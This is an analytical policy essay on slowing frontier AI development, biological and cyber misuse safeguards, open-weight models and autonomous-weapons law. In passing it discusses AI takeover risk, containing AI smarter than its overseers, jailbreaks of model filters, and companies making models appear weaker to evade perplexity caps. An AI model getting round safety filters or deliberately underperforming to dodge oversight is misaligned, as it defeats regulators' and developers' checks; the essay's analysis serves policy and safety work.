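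To enforce the lag, auditors would have to look at what models do inside a company and decide what counts as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with practice. It would like to exempt safety research and monitoring, but a company could disguise other research as either. If the exemptions made the rule too easy to evade, the group would drop them. The law would also have to define when an old model with many small improvements becomes a new one.

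The last option is a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given future period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit, such as 1% a month. The group takes the 1% figure from the scenario that Gan's model also uses. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined chance would be about 42%. The group admits that its limit is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

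A risk cap would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, which a limit on computing power would not. However, a company could get around the cap without hiding anything, by persuading the assessors that its models are safer than they are. A government could also pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and a biased judgement is harder to prove than a false record of computing power.

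In August the group called this its best guess at the ideal system, but by 30 November one of its researchers was arguing against using it yet. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Approval would therefore rest on disputed judgements made under commercial pressure. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this argument. Even with extensive access, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

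### How much time each rule would buy

Amodei has proposed a shorter version of the lag, a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend. Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days and has also delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of these measures (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), and Larsen and Dean estimated the effect of a cap on computing power.

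| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run, while research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| At most 15% of computing power for making models more capable, from January 2027 | About a year until AI begins improving itself explosively |

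These are mostly medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a single group that favours slowing down, but the differences between them are still informative. Postponing one training run gains almost nothing if researchers keep working in the meantime, while limiting the research itself gains much more. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

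The best time to start is also disputed. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, whereas current ones provide plenty of useful evidence. Members of the AI Futures Project agree on slowing down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030, but in August they disagreed about whether to slow down immediately. After AI reaches that level, they most want extra time late in the process, when AI can help more with safety research. In Gan's model, pausing earlier is usually better because near the end even running the models is dangerous.

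### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies that agree to slow down need a common measure of how far their AI has advanced. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, a version of pretraining loss. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

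A model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, so the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rise and fall together. Because lower values mean a better model, a limit on either measure would forbid companies from going below a set value.

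A company could therefore evade the limit by making its model look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model which never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. In the example above, if the model gave the last token a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/4, its perplexity would rise from 4 to 16, even though it predicted the other three tokens equally well. Auditors would have to inspect the training code and data for such tricks, and perhaps retrain the model to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

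Honest companies can also get different perplexities for equally capable models, because they divide text into tokens differently. If a competitor's model split the same text into eight shorter tokens and gave the whole text the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 2. Measuring uncertainty per character would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of texts for testing every company's models.

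The more serious weakness is that perplexity, like any measure based on pretraining loss, does not reflect later training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's released figures, pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years that separate GPT-5.2 from GPT-4. If those figures are right, a limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have stopped very little of OpenAI's progress in that time. It would restrict more now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

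Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but he thinks companies could easily inflate their perplexity. Anthropic's experience supports his warning about a shift to reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, the company has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

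Larsen and colleagues share much of this concern. They think further training of existing models could plausibly already produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party applied it, because companies could add to the standard once they had one. Their position seems right as long as nobody treats the limit as sufficient.

### Banning superintelligence

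In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill covers precursors because a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. But precursors are difficult to define. A ban on early precursors gives plenty of warning but also covers many ordinary systems, while a ban on only those that appear just before superintelligence leaves existing products alone but might not take effect in time. In November the magazine *Reason* attacked the bill, arguing that it would criminalise today's AI.

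A law that bans AI by listing prohibited traits could outlaw existing models. If the list included the ability to break into a corporate network without human help, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 might both be illegal, because both have completed a simulated attack of this kind. The ban might apply even to hospitals and banks that want to use them to find their own weaknesses. Supporters could answer that models with this ability ought to be restricted. If so, the law should restrict them explicitly and provide for existing users, since a company that learns only after release that its product is illegal has had no chance to comply.

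In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This ban would also have to define which uses of AI it prohibits. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei explains that AI companies have for years used AI for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. He contrasts this with a model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he says AI cannot yet do. A ban that covered the routine tasks would outlaw ordinary engineering, but a ban on only fully autonomous development could leave almost all of the acceleration untouched. A waiting period is easier to apply because it depends partly on a date that inspectors can check.

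### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have paused their own research before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

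Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most of the work resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them later as the work proved safer than many had feared.

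The episode shows that a pause can end, and that people inside a field can start one before anyone is hurt. It also worked because Berg's group named particular experiments, which the Pacing the Frontier signatories did not do for AI. But the comparison with AI fails in several ways:

- Much of the research depended on public money, so the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants. Frontier AI companies live on investment and sales.
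- Biologists had a plausible means of containment when they restarted. Nobody yet has an equally convincing way to contain an AI system that is more capable than its overseers.
- The moratorium lasted about seven months and affected a small number of experiments, while serious proposals for AI would restrict the main business of very large companies for a year or more.

Asilomar also did nothing about governments that wanted biological weapons. In the same years, the Soviet Union was building Biopreparat, a secret programme that later used genetic engineering to develop them.

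### Objections and replies

Opponents of slowing down first cite the benefits people would lose. Amodei, who supports pacing but opposes a pause, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. Such losses are real, but their size depends heavily on the rule. Under a limit on computing power for research, people could keep using existing models, and perhaps use them more. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. People would still miss the additional benefits of better models for as long as the limit lasted, or forever under a permanent ban.

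Some opponents of a pause fear that development would never restart. In the LessWrong forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress relies on a wave of investment, so a pause would probably cause a long slump. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) replies that people are unlikely to forget such a valuable technology. Her reply is persuasive, but investors who had lost a lot of money might still take years to return.

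Others fear that during a slowdown, researchers may keep discovering better methods they aren't allowed to use, and that companies could apply them all at once when the limit ends. This stored-up progress is called an overhang. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that a government could lift the limit gradually.

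The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the American companies could use the time to protect their models against theft.

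On these estimates, the United States could slow down for up to about a year without losing its lead, and could speed up again if China came close. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei's milder approach risks less if China refuses to cooperate, but it gains much less time.

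Enforcement is easiest for rules about computing power, because frontier development needs large numbers of chips and inspectors can check how companies use them. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as some banks do for their regulators. Anthropic has begun to do this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents.

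Improvements in algorithms are harder to control than computing power. A company can obey a limit on computing power and still make faster progress if its researchers learn to use what they are allowed more efficiently. Larsen and colleagues therefore propose restricting research into better training methods as well. Inspectors could look for experiments on such methods, but they could not stop researchers from thinking of them.

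## Closing routes to biological, chemical and cyber attack

Limits on development do not affect models that are already available, some of which could help an attacker. But an attacker needs more than a model, so governments and companies can interrupt an attack at several points.

### From intent to harm

Someone who wants to cause mass harm has to learn how to do it, obtain materials or tools, get them to work and reach a vulnerable target. Each of these needs gives defenders an opportunity:

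| What the attacker needs | Biological or chemical attack | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| Useful answers from a model | Refusals and filters | Refusals and filters |
| Access to the strongest models | Checks on who the user is | Checks on who the user is |
| Materials | Screening of DNA orders, controls on pathogens and toxic chemicals | Almost nothing to control |
| A vulnerable target | Vaccines, early detection, protective equipment | Repair of software flaws |

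Developers train AI models to refuse certain requests. A filter, or classifier, is a separate AI system that looks for signs of misuse. It can still block a dangerous answer if a user gets around this training.

Several imperfect barriers can together stop most attackers. If four barriers each stopped half of the attackers who reached them, and getting past one made it no easier to get past the next, only one attacker in 16 would succeed. In practice, someone who can get past one barrier is more likely to get past the others. A trained biologist with a laboratory job, for example, doesn't need a model's advice and looks like an ordinary customer to a company that sells DNA, so the barriers work best against amateurs.

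Governments have long controlled the materials for chemical weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare certain toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them, and must admit international inspectors. Synthetic DNA is harder to control because customers can order sequences of their own design.

### What models added in a real laboratory

AI models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

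The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant, either overall or on any single task. The model users did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, especially growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

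The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, the rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and a trial of this size would have missed that effect about two times in three.

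It also shows little about later models. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared, six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so a real attacker would face obstacles that they did not.

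Developers' own ratings rose after the trial. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon. That threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, fairly similar to the trial's participants. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

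These ratings are compatible with the trial. They concern models released more than a year later, and a developer may apply safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, whereas a trial measures whether there is a detectable effect. Anthropic had also judged in June that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which a trial with beginners cannot test. Trials with trained biologists would be more informative about this risk, but also more dangerous to run and publish.

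### Screening orders for DNA

Scientists design DNA on a computer and order it from companies that make it and send it by post. A gene of 1,000 letters can cost less than $100. Many sellers voluntarily screen these orders, roughly as follows:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a close match, a specialist examines the order, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
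3. The seller checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.
4. The seller fills the order, asks for more information or refuses, and may alert the authorities.

American law does not require sellers to do any of this, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from the advocacy group ARI. Under a 2024 federal framework, recipients of federal research money were to buy only from sellers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

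A bipartisan US Senate bill, introduced in early 2026, would require DNA sellers to screen orders, verify customers and submit to audits. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* puts the maximum penalties at $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton, one of the sponsors, lists several DNA companies among the bill's supporters. These companies have a commercial reason to want a law, because sellers that screen carefully must compete with those that save money by not doing so.

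Even universal screening would miss some orders. A customer could divide a suspicious design among several sellers, each of which would see only a harmless-looking part. The Senate bill would require sellers to help detect split orders without revealing their customers' data to one another. Some laboratories also own machines that make DNA, so they don't need to order it.

AI can also weaken screening by redesigning a sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles anything in the database. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that redesigned versions of dangerous proteins had got past commercial screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), a review of the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, criticises the bill for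 not addressing this problem. The bill itself describes screening as a stopgap until the government has a broader biosecurity system.

These gaps are reasons to improve screening rather than to keep it voluntary. Screening works whichever AI model an attacker has used, and it also hinders people who don't need AI. ARI estimates that about 100,000 people can already engineer a pandemic virus. Even if the true number is a tenth of that, filters in AI models will do little to stop those 10,000 people, but many of them would still have to order DNA.

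### Restricted release

For cyber attacks there are no such materials to control, so prevention depends more on who can use the strongest models and how quickly people repair software. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use the first to help with the second. It kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to selected defenders, an arrangement that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes as differential access. The release had three stages:

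1. On 7 April, 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received the model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported flaws privately to the people who maintain the software and kept the details secret until a fix was ready.
2. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters on dangerous subjects. Approved defenders received the same model without the cyber filters, under the name Mythos 5.
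3. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access for which security professionals can apply.

The case for this caution depends on how much better the model was than its competitors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

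Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. A start-up also claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used as examples.

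In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, points out that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

The evidence supports a restriction, but it could give defenders only a few months. If other developers kept to the trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's level by about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Mythos Preview, was only about four months behind it. Restricted release also helps large organisations first, although small teams of volunteers maintain much of the software those organisations rely on. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, far less than the $100 million it gave in free use of the model.

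### Two errors a filter can make

A filter can let misuse through or block legitimate work, and making it stricter reduces the first error at the expense of the second. Suppose a request has a probability p of coming from an attacker. Answering an attacker adds expected harm H, and blocking an honest user loses a benefit B. The filter should block the request when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If H is $1 million and B is $20, the filter should block any request with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of being malicious. Almost everyone it blocks will be innocent. If H is only $10,000, the limit rises to about 1 in 500. A strict filter is therefore easier to defend for biology, where one successful attack could kill very many people, than for ordinary hacking.

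Developers can also ease the trade-off between the two errors. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This makes B smaller because the user still gets some help. Identity checks make p smaller for approved users, so a developer can safely relax the filter for them.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters act in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. This average doesn't show how unevenly the filters affect users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the filters caught every one, the total could still be below 5%, but no biologist would get the full model. At launch, Anthropic rerouted most biology and chemistry requests. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his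 routine defensive tasks to the weaker model.

Blocking this work also holds back useful drug research. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for the company's own scientists. But Anthropic is cautious because of the same abilities. Without special training, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect a gene-therapy virus better than AI systems built for work on proteins, and Anthropic worries that this skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

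It is also hard to test whether the filters let attacks through. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, a reported way around the safeguards led to the June export controls. Anthropic keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days, which helps it notice attacks that the filters miss. This is sensible, but some customers with confidential data will dislike it.

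### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install a fix. The maintainers must first confirm the report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and publish it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that cost and lack of staff can delay or prevent the use of fixes even where they exist.

In November 2026, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. If those 217 fixes took seven months, clearing the rest at the same pace would take about 13 years. The situation is probably better than this estimate suggests, since maintainers may fix the worst flaws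 first and AI can help write the repairs. But a better model for finding flaws does not help defenders much if they already know of thousands they have not fixed.

An emergency in October involving PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, tested how well defenders use a head start. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, and reported them privately. Word leaked, and attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before PHP's maintainers released fixes, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP. Organisations including the BBC temporarily limited access to their sites. A small team of maintainers had known about the underlying bug for two years, according to Ferreira (2026) in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem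 reveals bug was known two years ago*.

The damage was smaller than many had feared. By 29 October, one monitoring firm had seen at least six successful attacks, as Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese group that had narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets and broken into 24, mostly two or three days after the fixes came out. The group focused on two firewalls that appeared to belong to a network affiliated with the US government. Dream found signs that the group had used the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi and installed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

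Attackers had to adapt their code to each kind of target, which probably slowed them down. Better AI will make this easier, so the next such flaw could do more damage. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the emergency was real or people overreacted. We can't tell from the low number of known attacks, because the alarm may have led people to install the fixes in time. Arghire (2026) reported on 23 November, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, that a new flaw had reopened the same route.

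Project Glasswing's early access was useful, but the PHP case suggests that funding maintainers and installing fixes faster would now help more than another model that finds flaws. Governments could pay for both without first agreeing on how to regulate AI.

### Models that anyone can download

Identity checks and filters outside the model work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they ask, block the answers or withdraw the model. The published model keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them with modest further training.

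Open tools create a similar problem. In December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China had probably used an AI tool called Artex to break into systems used by the CIA and the FBI. According to *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a Chinese engineer had released Artex as open-source software that summer to help organisations test their own security, and others later adapted it for attacks. Artex is a framework rather than a model, and it automates the stages of an attack, but its author could not recall it either.

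The best time to reduce the risk of an open-weight model is before its release. Developers can train a copy to be as harmful as possible and test how dangerous it is, since attackers could do the same training. OpenAI did this before it published open-weight models in August 2025. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that models trained without certain biological texts were hard to retrain on the missing subject, though they could still use such information if a user supplied it. Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which no developer would want to remove.

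After a dangerous open-weight model is released, websites can stop hosting it, but defenders mostly have to rely on DNA screening, patched software and other protections that don't depend on the model's developer. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so defenders can look at what closed models can do to anticipate what anyone may soon be able to download.

Openness also has large benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on confidential records without sending them to another company, and independent researchers can study the model's inner workings. Small security teams can search their own code for vulnerabilities without applying for approval. Customers keep the model even if its developer changes the terms or a government intervenes. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not affect anyone who was using a downloaded model.

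These benefits justify publishing the weights of most models, because an attacker would gain little that isn't already available. But developers should not release the weights of a model that would substantially help someone cause a pandemic if an attacker retrained it, since a mistake could kill very many people and nobody could undo the release. For models that help with hacking, it may be enough to delay publication until maintainers have repaired the most important software, but that could take a long time if they continue to fix flaws as slowly as they did in 2026.

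## Limits on military use of AI

Filters and customer checks do little to restrain a government's own use of AI. Limits on that use have to come from the law of war or from the companies and countries that supply the technology.

### Legal review of new weapons

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, already requires states to check weapons in advance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any member state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The 1977 protocol has more than 170 members. The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not joined, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

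Each state reviews its own weapons. Typically, lawyers in the defence ministry examine a weapon's design and test results with help from engineers and doctors. No international body checks these reviews, and states do not have to publish them.

The reviewers look first for a treaty that bans the weapon outright. They then apply two general rules, which prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can contain. With a rifle they can more or less stop there, because a soldier will decide whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon makes part of that decision, so reviewers also need to ask whether a commander could use it within the rules on attacks:

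- Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians.
- Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify a target, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Whether a weapon can meet these rules depends on where an army uses it. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of military lorries and mistakes 5% of civilian lorries for military ones. In a desert with ten military lorries for every civilian one, only about 0.5% of the lorries it picks out are civilian. In a town with 50 civilian lorries for every military one, about 72% are civilian. Reviewers could approve the drone for the desert alone, but that restriction protects civilians only if commanders follow it.

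Software updates also complicate legal reviews of weapons. A rifle stays the same after lawyers approve it, but a drone's targeting software can change. If engineers update the software every two weeks and a review takes three months, six newer versions will exist by the time the lawyers finish.

Under the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), states should conduct a legal review of any change that significantly affects how a weapon finds, selects and attacks targets. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly alter its own mission by learning as it operates. But each state would decide for itself which changes are significant, and might not review one that seems small, such as retraining a model to recognise one new vehicle, even though this can make the model worse at recognising others.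 It would be safer to rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and repeat the legal review whenever the results get worse.

Even this modest duty to review may not bind every state. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, accepted the experts' work on the understanding that each state conducts reviews only as far as its existing obligations require. Those obligations may require little of a country outside the protocol.

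### The ban on blinding lasers

States can also ban a weapon before armies adopt it. The clearest case is the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. By then, the US Army had developed a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser for sale. Sweden and Switzerland had pressed for a ban since 1986, and the Red Cross had gathered medical evidence about the injuries. The United States resisted until it changed its policy in September 1995, and states adopted the protocol the next month.

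The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons passed by consensus, under the same convention that now deals with autonomous weapons. The consensus rule therefore doesn't make a ban on autonomous weapons impossible, but conditions in 1995 were unusually favourable.

| Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A narrow definition, based on the weapon's purpose, left rangefinders and other military lasers alone | The definition under discussion covers many kinds of weapon |
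| Ordinary weapons could do the same job | A drone that needs no operator keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link |
| No army relied on them | Some armies may have begun to use them |
| Soldiers feared that lasers would blind them too | Public unease is strongest about machines that target people |

The most important difference is military value. The laser ban had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because states gave up so little. A state could gain a lot by cheating on a ban on autonomous weapons, and a drone that waits for permission to attack may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting.

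There is still time to act before autonomous weapons become widespread. Activists say armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but widespread use has not begun, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The nearest equivalent to the laser ban would be a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, proposes this and would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Navies could then keep their automatic missile defences. Armies would still lose a capability they value, since forces in Ukraine already use drones to hunt individual soldiers.

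### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Between 2024 and 2026, an expert group led by Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted elements of a possible agreement without settling whether it would be binding.

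The group's December 2025 draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. It would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Much of this restates existing law. The draft's list of practical measures is more useful. It includes limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and making sure people can switch the weapon off in time.

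In September 2026, US and Russian diplomats forced the removal of several safeguards during UN talks on AI weapons, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). One safeguard would have required people to review targets selected by AI. Tan (2026), relaying the same investigation for China's state news agency in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, mentions two more, which would have required that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that their users consider ethics. The *Post* relied on documents and three people who knew about the talks. It reported that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Two diplomats also told Le Poidevin of Reuters that both countries had proposed late deletions.

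The final text still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, as Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) acknowledges. But the text no longer mentions design and development, and it covers humanitarian law rather than all international law. Omitting design and development matters a great deal for prevention, because engineers decide during development how much control an operator will have.

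The definition fared better. In den Bosch recorded that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid it by describing an armed drone as a surveillance aircraft.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but its members disagreed about what should follow. According to the transcript of a preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. It said that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war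 were not written with automated targeting in mind.

Russia is right that existing law applies, and the December draft includes the same position. Some autonomous weapons may also be more accurate than the weapons they replace. But a general duty to take precautions does not specify how long a drone may search for targets unsupervised, or over how large an area. Two armies can set very different limits and both claim to obey the law, so the case for more specific rules is strong even if the general ones are sound.

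Support for such rules was broad before the review conference of 16 to 21 November. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, up from 42 a year earlier. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. The committee chair, Peru's ambassador, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, while Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted 25 days and a draft treaty in 2027.

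In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes the conference's last night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been deleted.

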